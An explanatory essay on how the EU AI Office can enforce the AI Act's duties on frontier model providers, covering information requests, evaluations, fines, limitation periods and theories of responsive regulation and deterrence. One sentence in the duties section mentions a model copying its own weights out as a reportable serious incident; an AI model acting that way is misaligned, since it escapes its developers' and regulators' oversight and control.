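# How a new AI regulator should begin enforcing rules on frontier models: guidance, warnings and fines

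## What must frontier developers do, and what can the AI Office do if they fail?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It was adopted in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it deals with finished products, such as software that sorts job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which firms can build into many products. Frontier models, the most capable ones of their day, all fall under this chapter. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market the model's "provider", wherever the company is based.

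National authorities enforce most of the rules on products, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, is the sole enforcer for general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, contrasts this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which national authorities enforce in coordination with one another. Within the Commission, the AI Office is responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and prepare fines.

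A new regulator with such powers has to decide in what order to use them. It can explain the rules and issue warnings before fining anyone, hoping that companies will cooperate, or it can fine early, fearing that they will otherwise think they can ignore the rules. The law determines how free the AI Office is to choose.

### The duties

*Article 53* of the AI Act, whose current text is on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives every provider four main duties. The provider must write technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and the results, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting rightholders' notices that opt their works out of data mining.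 It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers that release a model under a free licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. The same article requires every provider to cooperate with the Commission. Providers based outside the Union must generally also appoint a representative inside it.

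Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable general-purpose models, have additional obligations. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

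Article 55, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, adds four more duties. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The Commission reads "serious incident" broadly, to include the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out.

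An outsider can quickly check compliance with some of these duties, such as whether a provider has published a training-data summary. But competent engineers may disagree about whether its testing reflects "the state of the art".

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The 2025 Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific measures, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

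The Code has modest legal force. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on it to show that they comply, but only until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Compliance with such a standard creates a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must start by assuming that the provider meets the duties the standard covers. The Code creates no such presumption. A signatory can still be in breach of the Act, and a company can refuse to sign without breaking any rule.

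Signing the Code does change how the European Commission intends to treat a company. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission says it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies outside the Code must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps, and they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter.

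Signing a code can also lower a fine. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments in a code into account when it sets the amount. Under the slightly weaker wording of the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, but only those the provider has put into practice. The company still pays something on either reading. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

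### Three dates, and two reasons for not fining

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines apply this later deadline to such a model throughout its life, but a model that first reached the market after 2 August 2025 gets no extra time. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that it did not change when the Commission's enforcement powers began.

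During the first year, providers' duties were legally binding, but the law did not yet allow the European Commission to fine or otherwise penalise providers that breached them. The Commission stressed in its guidelines that the missing powers did not "put into question the applicability of the obligations". It could still decide which models carried systemic risk.

Since August 2026, if the Commission leaves a breach unpunished, it does so by choice, which is called forbearance. The AI Office has announced that it intends to exercise some. In a Service Desk answer about what would change in August, the Commission called technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". In these informal talks, the AI Office and a provider go over how the provider meets its duties. The AI Office had held them throughout the first year and expected to "continue and, if anything, intensify" them. It "may"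 use its formal powers where the talks are not sufficient.

A year without fines can mean that the Commission could not yet impose them or that it chose not to. In the spring of 2026 it had no power to fine, so a company that saw no fines then learned nothing about its resolve. A company would learn something if it broke the rules in 2027, knew that the AI Office was aware, and still heard nothing. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, so before then there may be no breach to forgive.

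### The powers, step by step

The mildest formal power is the request for information. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it has to keep, or for anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what information is required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

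*Article 92* then allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. In either case, it must first consult a board of member state representatives, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

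The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines. It lets the Commission request a model's source code, its weights and access to the servers that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the testers did.

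Before it takes either step, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act itself provides for this dialogue, unlike a technical compliance dialogue, and an invitation to a structured dialogue has legal effects of its own. If the step is testing, the purpose of the dialogue is to learn how the provider tests its model internally and what safeguards it has. The Act uses "may" each time, so the AI Office can skip the dialogue.

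*Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out duties on documents, copyright and representation. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce that risk. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a provider that does not comply can be fined.

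The Commission's power to request compliance measures covers Articles 53 and 54 but, oddly, not Article 55, which contains the safety duties. This leaves it with fewer intermediate options for enforcing the duties that matter most. If a provider tests its model poorly, the Commission apparently cannot simply use this power to tell the provider to test properly. It would have to evaluate the model first and find a serious risk, or restrict the model, or fine the provider for the infringement.

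A structured dialogue can also end the matter. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to take measures against that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Only providers of such models have this option. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares it to EU competition law, in which a company can settle an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law. The Act lists no separate fine for breaking these binding commitments, but the implementing regulation allows the Commission to reopen proceedings it has closed.

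Finally, *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the ceiling for providers with turnover above €500 million, which include the largest developers. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The corresponding ceilings are 4% under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

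The Commission may fine a provider that has, intentionally or negligently, done any of the following:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to answer a request for information, or answered it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- refused access to a model for an evaluation.

The same ceiling applies to all four. Some commentary gets this wrong, including Christoph's article, which gives a maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access. The Act does set that lower ceiling, but for wrong information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products, as the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* overview explains. A model provider that hides a document from the Commission therefore risks the same maximum fine as one that neglects its safety testing. The actual fines would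 presumably differ, since the Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Act requires enforcement powers to be used in a set order at only two points. The AI Office can test a model for compliance only after finding the available information insufficient, and the Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. The Commission does not have to try a dialogue or request measures before it moves to fine a provider for a plain infringement. Christoph describes the powers as "designed to escalate in sequence", but gradual escalation is a policy that the Act permits, and the AI Office could drop it in a particular case without any change to the law.

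The AI Office also lacks full control over which cases reach it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, several outsiders can press for action. Firms that build on a model can lodge complaints about its provider, and national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. After a formal alert from the scientific panel, the AI Office must decide within two weeks whether to use the powers in Articles 91 to 93.

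### How a fine comes about, and how late it can come

The Commission's implementing regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did. A case that may end in a fine starts when the Commission opens proceedings. It can request information, test a model or request measures before then, so proceedings may open late in an investigation. The Commission then sends the provider its preliminary findings, which state in writing what it believes the provider did wrong. The provider may see the Commission's file, with confidential parts protected, and may reply in up to 50 pages.

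The provider has at least 21 days to submit its defence. The draft of March 2026 allowed only 14, as the law firm CMS reported in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). After that the Commission can decide. The regulation sets no other minimum period for the defence, so in a simple case, such as a flat refusal to hand over a document, the Commission could impose a fine quite quickly.

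The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. The measures can go as far as keeping a model off the market. The regulator can therefore start with friendly talks and still act on a danger before they finish. But this power may be open to challenge, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. A provider that suddenly lost its European market would probably ask the Court whether an implementing regulation can create them.

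The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. If the conduct continues, the five years begin on the day it stops. Any step the Commission takes for its investigation restarts the period, and the regulation expressly includes requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. However often the period restarts, it ends after ten years, plus any time the matter spends before the Court of Justice.

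Suppose a provider launches a new model in September 2026 without a training-data summary and publishes the summary on 1 March 2027. The five-year period starts that day and runs until March 2032. If the Commission sends a request for information about the omission in February 2032, the period restarts and runs until February 2037. An invitation to a structured dialogue in 2036 would restart it again, but the ten-year limit would still expire in March 2037.

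A fine imposed in 2031 for something a company did in late 2026 is therefore as lawful as one imposed within months. The AI Office can spend years on persuasion without losing its legal power to punish, provided it acts before the limitation period runs out. It is unclear whether the informal technical compliance dialogues it prefers also restart that period. The regulation does not list them among the actions that do, but the list is not exhaustive, and the Commission could argue that a dialogue about a suspected breach forms part of an investigation. The AI Office could remove the doubt by sending a single formal letter.

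It is less clear whether the Commission can fine providers for conduct before August 2026. The guidelines are clear only that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will use fines to enforce the rules against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". A provider that had a duty from August 2025 and was still neglecting it a year later could therefore be fined. If it began complying in July 2026, the guidelines give the Commission no obvious basis for a fine. The limitation period does not resolve this, because a time limit on the power to fine does not show that the power covers earlier conduct.

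A provider in that position would invoke the principle that authorities may not punish retroactively. The Commission could reply that the duty was already binding and that the Act had delayed only its enforcement. The same argument could arise over a breach that began before the date and continued after it, since the length of an infringement affects the fine and it is unclear whether the first year counts. Both questions will remain uncertain until the Court rules. Signatories of the Code have a further defence. The Commission promised to regard them as acting in good faith if they did not carry out every commitment at once during the first year. That promise concerns commitments under the Code, but it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a signatory over the corresponding duty in the Act.

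### Warning without a formal warning

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can issue a warning when a company's plans are likely to break the law, and a reprimand when the company has already broken it. A reprimand is a formal finding of a breach and can be issued without a fine. The AI Act gives the Commission neither tool against providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* page lists the articles in the relevant section, Articles 88 to 94. They cover monitoring, alerts, information, evaluations, measures and procedural rights, but not warnings or reprimands, and Article 101 adds only fines.

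The AI Office therefore has to use instruments meant for other purposes as warnings. A request for information will often be enough, since it must mention the fines, as must a request for access to a model. Either request shows a company that the Commission is looking at it, but not that the Commission has found anything. An invitation to a structured dialogue signals a more definite concern. A request for measures under Article 93 is stronger still, because it specifies what the provider has to change, and the provider can be punished for refusing.

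Preliminary findings come closest to a reprimand because they set out the suspected breach. But they are provisional, and they belong to proceedings whose purpose is to impose a fine. If the Commission then concludes that it has no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a decision, and no provision allows it to formally record a breach without fining the provider. Binding commitments also end a matter without such a record. A provider could therefore go through several rounds of correction with the AI Office and have no official record of a breach, which would leave the Commission with less to cite if it later wanted to treat the company as a repeat offender.

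## Why would a regulator begin with persuasion rather than punishment?

The AI Act lets the Commission decide whether to start with persuasion or fines. The usual case for starting with persuasion is responsive regulation, a theory named after Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). When they wrote the book, people had long disagreed about whether companies obey only under threat of tough sanctions or whether gentle persuasion works. Most regulators favoured persuasion, while most academics favoured sanctions. *Responsive Regulation* argues that a regulator should persuade first, punish a firm that takes advantage of this, and ease off once the firm complies.

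### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's responses in an enforcement pyramid. The wide base stands for what the regulator does most often, and the narrow top for what it hardly ever does. Their example, which they thought might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, has six levels:

1. Persuasion: the inspector explains what is wrong and asks the firm to fix it. Most cases should end here.
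2. A warning letter, which puts the firm on written notice.
3. A civil penalty, meaning a fine without a criminal trial.
4. Criminal prosecution, which adds the disgrace of a court case.
5. Temporary closure of the plant or suspension of the firm's licence.
6. Permanent loss of the licence.

The regulator moves to a harsher response when a milder one has failed. A fine influences only a firm that cares about the cost, whereas closing a plant or revoking a licence stops the activity whatever the firm's motives.

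Different fields need different levels of enforcement. The AI Office has no formal warning between its informal talks and its fines, and no licence to revoke. The Commission can also restrict a dangerous model before fining anyone, so its powers do not form a simple scale from mild to severe.

The book adds a similar pyramid for whole industries. At the base, an industry regulates itself. If that fails, each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. Above that, the state writes the rules and may punish breaches, and at the top it must punish them. The AI Act mixes these levels, since the Code of Practice is voluntary but the duties it covers are legally binding.

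### Why the top has to exist

A company that faces no consequences for stalling can use talks to delay compliance. Ayres and Braithwaite draw here on an economic model by Langbein and Kerwin, in which firms hold out even when compliance is cheap, because delay postpones the cost and the regulator may offer concessions to end it. Holding out is no longer worthwhile only if it brings heavier penalties or closer inspection.

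A regulator needs more than a severe maximum penalty. Some agencies can punish a television station only by taking it off the air, which is so drastic that they can hardly ever do it, and the stations know this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to have sanctions of varying severity, so that there is always one that fits the breach and that the public will accept. The AI Office has no warning among its sanctions, but the Commission can set a fine at any amount below the ceiling, which still gives it a range of penalties.

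Their evidence that strong powers allow gentle regulation is thin. In an earlier study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, that had enormous powers but almost never used them. Commentators described the tribunal's method as "regulation by raised eyebrows". The data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. An agency may leave its powers unused because firms obey it or because it has given up on enforcement.

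A regulator with weak penalties can rely on bluff for a while. The sociologist Keith Hawkins observed British water pollution inspectors at a time when courts imposed trivial fines. The inspectors played up the humiliation of appearing in court and made prosecution seem inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this would last in a country where firms litigate more, since one determined company could expose the bluff. Frontier developers can afford the lawyers to do that.

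### The game between a firm and a regulator

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, gave much the same advice without assuming that any company acts from conscience. He started with two pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions more than the required scrubber would have, at a cost of perhaps $2 million a year. In another, a firm fought a similar rule and installed the smallest legal scrubber, which cut emissions less and probably cost more than $3 million a year.

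The firm and the agency both gain from cooperating, but each can cheat the other. The firm may exaggerate how much it has cut its emissions, and the agency may accept the cheaper method and later demand the scrubber as well. The firm and agency that did cooperate were so wary of each other that the firm reported its progress in formal letters and the agency would discuss them only by phone.

Scholz modelled this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. The game repeats, so each side can respond to what the other did before. With simple numbers in place of his dollar figures, the firm's payoffs in one round are:

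| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Firm evades | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, the firm evades, because evading gives it a higher payoff whatever the regulator does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). In a repeated game, the firm also has to consider how the regulator will treat it next time. The weight the firm gives to a payoff one round ahead is *w*, a number between 0 and 1. If *w* is 0.8, a payoff in the next round counts for 80% of the same payoff now. The weight is lower if the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

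Suppose that the regulator starts out flexible but, after one breach, stays strict forever. A firm that always complies gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − *w*) in total. A firm that evades gets T once and P ever after, worth T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Compliance is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Under tit for tat, the regulator starts out flexible and then copies the firm's last move. It is strict in the round after a breach and flexible again once the firm has complied. The firm can now try alternating, evading in one round and complying in the next. That gives it T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²). For compliance to be at least as good as this, the firm also needs

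*w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

If neither constant evasion nor alternation beats compliance, no other strategy does, a result Scholz took from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. With these payoffs, tit for tat therefore requires a weight of at least two-thirds.

Forgiveness therefore makes cheating worthwhile for some firms. A firm with a weight of 0.6 would comply if one breach lost it the regulator's trust forever, but under tit for tat it would do better to cheat every other round. However, forgiveness also gives a firm that has already cheated a reason to stop. Under tit for tat, if a firm with a weight of 0.8 evaded in the last round and now returns to compliance, it gets 0 once and then 3 in every later round, worth 12 in total. If it keeps evading, it gets 1 in every round, worth 5 in total. If the regulator never forgave, the firm would have no reason to comply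 again.

In Scholz's example, which used the California costs, cooperation required a weight of only 0.5. He estimated the weight for an average industrial company at about 0.8, based on its cost of capital. On those figures, most firms would cooperate.

The result assumes that the regulator sees the breach, meets the same firm again and responds quickly. Scholz treats slow detection as a longer round. If the regulator needs two years rather than one to learn what a firm did, a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.64, which is too low for tit for tat to work with the payoffs in the table. At four years the weight is about 0.41, and even permanent retaliation fails. The fine can arrive later, as long as the firm knows by the end of the round what to expect.

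The AI Office can spot a missing training-data summary in a day, but it may take years to learn that a provider tested its model badly. The case for starting gently is therefore much stronger for duties whose breaches are quick to detect. It may also be weaker for a developer that expects the next year or two to decide who leads the market, because that developer may care little about its later dealings with the regulator.

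Scholz found that, in this model, the gap between how the regulator treats firms that cooperate and firms that do not matters more than the size of the fine. Raising every penalty by the same amount leaves the required weight unchanged. The more a regulator demands of cooperative firms, the less they gain from cooperating, and above some level they do better to fight.

### What early punishment can destroy

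The firms in Scholz's model care only about money, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought that most managers also want to obey the law and do their work well. They thought a regulator who starts with threats can damage this motive. They relied largely on Braithwaite's interviews and observation in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. Some nursing home managers did costly things for their residents even where inspectors never took anyone to court. When asked why, they said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what residents needed.

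The book gives the example of a taxpayer, Smith, who misreads a rule and claims too much. If the auditor treats him as a cheat, he resists. If the auditor assumes he made an honest mistake, Smith is more likely to apologise and pay. Whole industries can also resist when regulators treat them as cheats. Companies share methods of legal resistance and keep to the letter of the rules while ignoring their purpose. The regulator responds with more detailed rules, which create new loopholes.

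Punitive inspectors also learn less. When Braithwaite accompanied nursing home inspectors, staff nearly always tipped the inspectors off about something. At a mine, the safety director might point to a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. People said much less to an inspector who arrived like a police officer. But they had less reason to talk to an agency that never punished anyone, since part of their motive was to stay out of trouble themselves. Such tips matter for frontier models because the developer's staff usually know most about what a model can do. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators have to rely on persuasion where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the rules.

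It is unclear how far this applies to large companies. The book cites more than fifty psychological experiments in which rewards, deadlines or surveillance reduced people's later motivation, but those it describes mostly involved children and students. Braithwaite's fieldwork found conscientious managers but did not estimate how common they are. The best-known figures are the impression of one official, Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price control office during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. If he was roughly right, persuasion works on most firms only because the regulator visibly punishes a few.

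### Firms that will not comply and firms that cannot

A fine gives an unwilling firm a reason to change, but a firm that does not know how to comply will not learn how from being fined. For such firms, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend persuading the management to accept expert advice.

Braithwaite later gave helping firms a larger place in the theory. *The essence of responsive regulation* (Braithwaite, 2011) reduces the theory to nine rules of thumb and sets a pyramid of supports beside the pyramid of sanctions. On his website, in *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite explains that the idea is to build on strengths as well as fix problems, so that leading firms raise their own standards and then pull the laggards up. He now regards flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid.

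A large AI developer can hire almost any expert it wants. If it cannot comply, the more likely reason is that nobody yet has a reliable way to do what the law requires, such as showing that a model lacks some dangerous ability. A fine would not produce that method. But a company that does not want to spend money on testing has an incentive to say that testing is too hard. The regulator can find out more by naming a specific method and a deadline. A firm that lacked only guidance will probably use the method, and a firm that ignores it can no longer claim that it did not know how to comply.

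### Outside groups as a check

Conditions that encourage cooperation also make favours easier, which raises the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. In the Australian study, agencies were more cooperative when they oversaw few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired from that industry. The AI Office supervises a handful of leading developers and needs staff who understand their work, so it probably faces the same risk.

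Many agencies rotate their inspectors or limit their discretion, but this makes cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose instead to bring in an outside group, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental organisation in pollution control. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. It could also embarrass a regulator that let a serious breach pass. Companies might win over the group as well, so rival groups should be able to compete for its place.

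The AI Act gives outsiders a much smaller role. They can complain or raise alerts, but they are not part of the technical compliance dialogues. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since a provider's security arrangements lose their value once too many people know them. But outsiders still can't easily tell whether the regulator is patiently persuading a provider or has been captured by it.

### Objections to starting at the base

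Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, accept that the pyramid was an advance but doubt that regulators should always begin at the bottom. Where a breach could cause a catastrophe, working up level by level may take too long. Defenders can reply that the gentle start is only a presumption. The Commission can also stop a danger while it is still talking to the company, because doing so is not a punishment. This reply works less well when the danger is hidden. If a provider has tested its model poorly, the regulator may not know there is an emergency, and the model stays in use while the talks continue.

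They also argue that a constant threat of sanctions can make truly voluntary compliance impossible, and that punishment may damage relations too much for the regulator to return to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite had tried to address the first problem by keeping the threat in the background. For example, an employee whose boss hands over $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague feels trusted, even though both know the boss could fire the employee for stealing the money. That feeling disappears if the boss mentions the threat. The AI Office has some trouble following this advice because the law requires it to mention fines in every formal request for information, which may be one reason to prefer informal talks.

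Some companies hardly respond to regulators because competition or the culture of their industry matters more to them. Baldwin and Black would start higher up the enforcement pyramid with such firms, at least where they are easy to identify. Ayres and Braithwaite were wary of sorting firms in advance, since the same company, and even the same manager, could be ruthless one month and responsible the next. With so few frontier developers, though, the AI Office can study each one closely, which supports Baldwin and Black's approach. Baldwin and Black also point out that a regulator has to find a breach before it can choose a response. In English fisheries, for example, nobody could say how many infringements went undetected.

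Responsive regulation can also treat similar breaches differently. Suppose two providers each publish a training-data summary three months late, and one apologises while the other argues. The AI Office might let the matter rest with the first and fine the second. Ayres and Braithwaite would answer that the firms behaved differently after the breach, and that the regulator should give ample warning before each step and remain subject to appeal in the courts. This is reasonable if the second firm was only stalling, but if it had an arguable legal point, the regulator would be punishing it for disagreeing. The risk of unfairness is greater when a regulator sorts firms by category. Scholz notes that the American workplace safety agency ran into political and legal trouble when it singled out particular industries. The Commission already plans to treat signatories of the Code differently from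 other providers.

Politics can also keep a regulator from moving beyond persuasion. Without political support for treating a breach as serious, firm action brings a backlash, and soft action suggests to companies that the breach did not matter. The legal scholar Christine Parker described this as a "compliance trap" in 2006. Scholz's model shows how a regulator can remain lenient without any corruption. In his pollution example, being strict gains the agency 25 tons of pollution cuts in any one round. If the agency values the political support it gets for leniency more than that, it will always be lenient, and firms will always evade. Ayres and Braithwaite propose milder sanctions that the regulator can use without a political fight. For poor countries whose governments struggle to confront powerful corporations, Braithwaite suggests escalating through networks of other organisations. Neither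 remedy helps much if the opposition is to enforcing the law at all.

Tit for tat also works only if companies expect retaliation, and a new regulator has no record to make them expect it. Scholz thought that new agencies might rely too much on strict enforcement, because the agencies did not yet know what worked and hostile firms needed time to see the benefits of cooperating. But he treated the enforcement of a new regulation as a special case, where a reputation for toughness might be critical to getting firms to comply early, and left it for further study.

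## When does a delayed fine still deter?

In Scholz's game, a company cooperates because a breach would make its later dealings with the regulator more expensive. A fine that arrives years after a breach can also deter, but only if the company expects it to cost more than the breach saves and believes the regulator will impose it, and delay can make both less likely.

### What a late fine is worth

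Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Let *Y* be what the offence brings in, *f* the money value of the punishment, *p* the chance of conviction, and *U* the value that the offender puts on a sum of money. The offence is then worth, on average,

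*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

A risk-neutral company treats a 20% chance of losing €300 million like a certain loss of €60 million. For such a company the formula simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, so a breach pays if the gain exceeds the chance of a fine times its size.

Becker discounted the earnings that a prisoner loses over a sentence, but he did not discount fines for delay. A late fine should be discounted too, because the company can invest the money until it has to pay. At a yearly discount rate *r*, an expected fine of *pf* due in *t* years is worth *pf*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today.

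Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, so the 3% ceiling allows a fine of up to €300 million. The provider saves €20 million a year by neglecting a duty, expects a 20% chance of receiving the maximum fine, and discounts future money at 10% a year. The table shows its savings up to the date when the fine would arrive, with the savings and the fine both at present value.

| Fine would arrive after | Expected fine | Savings by then |
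|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €55m | €18m |
| 2 years | €50m | €35m |
| 3 years | €45m | €50m |
| 4 years | €41m | €63m |

The breach becomes profitable if the fine takes longer than about two years and nine months, mainly because the savings keep growing. Between the first year and the fourth, they grow by €45 million, while discounting reduces the value of the expected fine by only about €14 million. If the provider neglected the duty for one year and then complied, it would save only €18 million, which is less than the €21 million present value of a fine imposed even ten years after that.

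A slow fine therefore loses most of its deterrent effect when the breach continues in the meantime. A regulator that needs years to prepare a fine can still deter companies if it stops the breach early. The Commission can do this more easily for the documentation and copyright duties, where it can request compliance directly, than for the safety duties, where it generally cannot.

The example overstates deterrence in one respect, because it assumes the maximum fine. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and will rarely impose that much. With a fine of €100 million, the provider would break even on a one-year breach and gain from any longer one. On the other hand, the maximum rises with the company's turnover. If turnover grew by 10% a year, the growth would cancel the discounting, and the expected fine after four years would still be worth €55 million, which is less than the savings.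 If turnover grew by 50% a year, the expected fine would be worth about €138 million, and the breach would no longer pay unless the savings had grown as well.

Becker pointed out that a regulator can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them harder. If offenders are neutral about risk, halving the chance of a fine and doubling its size leaves deterrence unchanged. Once the fine reaches a legal ceiling, however, the regulator can add deterrence only by making the fine more likely or quicker. In the example, a 7% chance of the maximum fine is enough to deter if the fine comes after one year, but if it comes after four years, the chance has to be at least 31%.

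Large companies often seem to face too low a chance of being caught, and fines too small, to deter them. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of the frauds committed by large listed corporations are ever detected. It also cites Atkinson's earlier finding that the largest violations of the American Clean Air Act were profitable even after the firms had paid their fines. Shareholders may then treat fines as a "cost of doing business". In the paper's model, a company that profits from misconduct can undo a fine on its managers by giving them more shares or by insuring them against it.

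In the same model, rewards for cooperation can increase misconduct. Reducing fines for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes also makes misconduct more profitable, so companies may do more of it before they report. In the example above, if the Commission halved the fine because the provider had signed the Code of Practice, the breach would become profitable after about a year and a half. Admati and colleagues assume that deterrence is too weak, so their result is not an argument against discounts that leave the fine larger than the gain. But it does mean that a regulator cannot safely combine a large discount with a long delay.

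### Watching past offenders more closely

A company may also obey because being caught once would bring more inspections and heavier fines afterwards. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, tried to explain why American firms mostly kept to environmental rules although inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and fines them lightly, and inspects a second group often and fines them heavily. A firm in the first group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the second, and can return only after an inspection finds it in compliance.

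Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme on 114 students, who played for money. The lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while the watched group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In one version, complying cost 200 a round but the expected fine in the watched group was only 150, so on Becker's reasoning nobody in that group should have complied.

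Whether past offenders gain by complying depends on their chance of release from the watched group. In this version, a player whom an inspection found in compliance had a 90% chance of going back to the lenient group. Each round also had a 90% chance of leading to another, so a player could expect ten rounds. A player in the watched group who never complied would pay an average of 150 a round, or 1,500 in all. One who complied until released, and then broke the rules until caught again, would pay about 877. If the chance of release were only 10%, that second plan would cost about 1,737, so never complying would be cheaper. As in Scholz's game, a regulator that never returns past offenders to the lenient group gives them little reason to improve.

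The students behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but the gap between the groups was smaller. They complied in 63% of decisions in the watched group and 11% in the lenient group, whereas perfectly rational students would have complied in 100% and 0%.

Rare fines can therefore sustain a good deal of compliance. But the scheme allows widespread breaches in the lenient group, and *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that it has no advantage if the regulator wants everyone to comply all the time. A firm that always complies has nothing to fear from being in the watched group, so the expected fine in the lenient group must exceed the cost of compliance, just as if there were only one group. Harrington's model is thus a poor guide for a duty where a single breach could do great harm.

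Harrington's model also assumes that the regulator knows more than the AI Office does. Raymond (*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, 1999) points out that the model's firms are all identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. He shows that the result need not hold without these assumptions. Frontier developers differ a good deal, and an outsider can hardly say what adequate safety testing would cost each of them.

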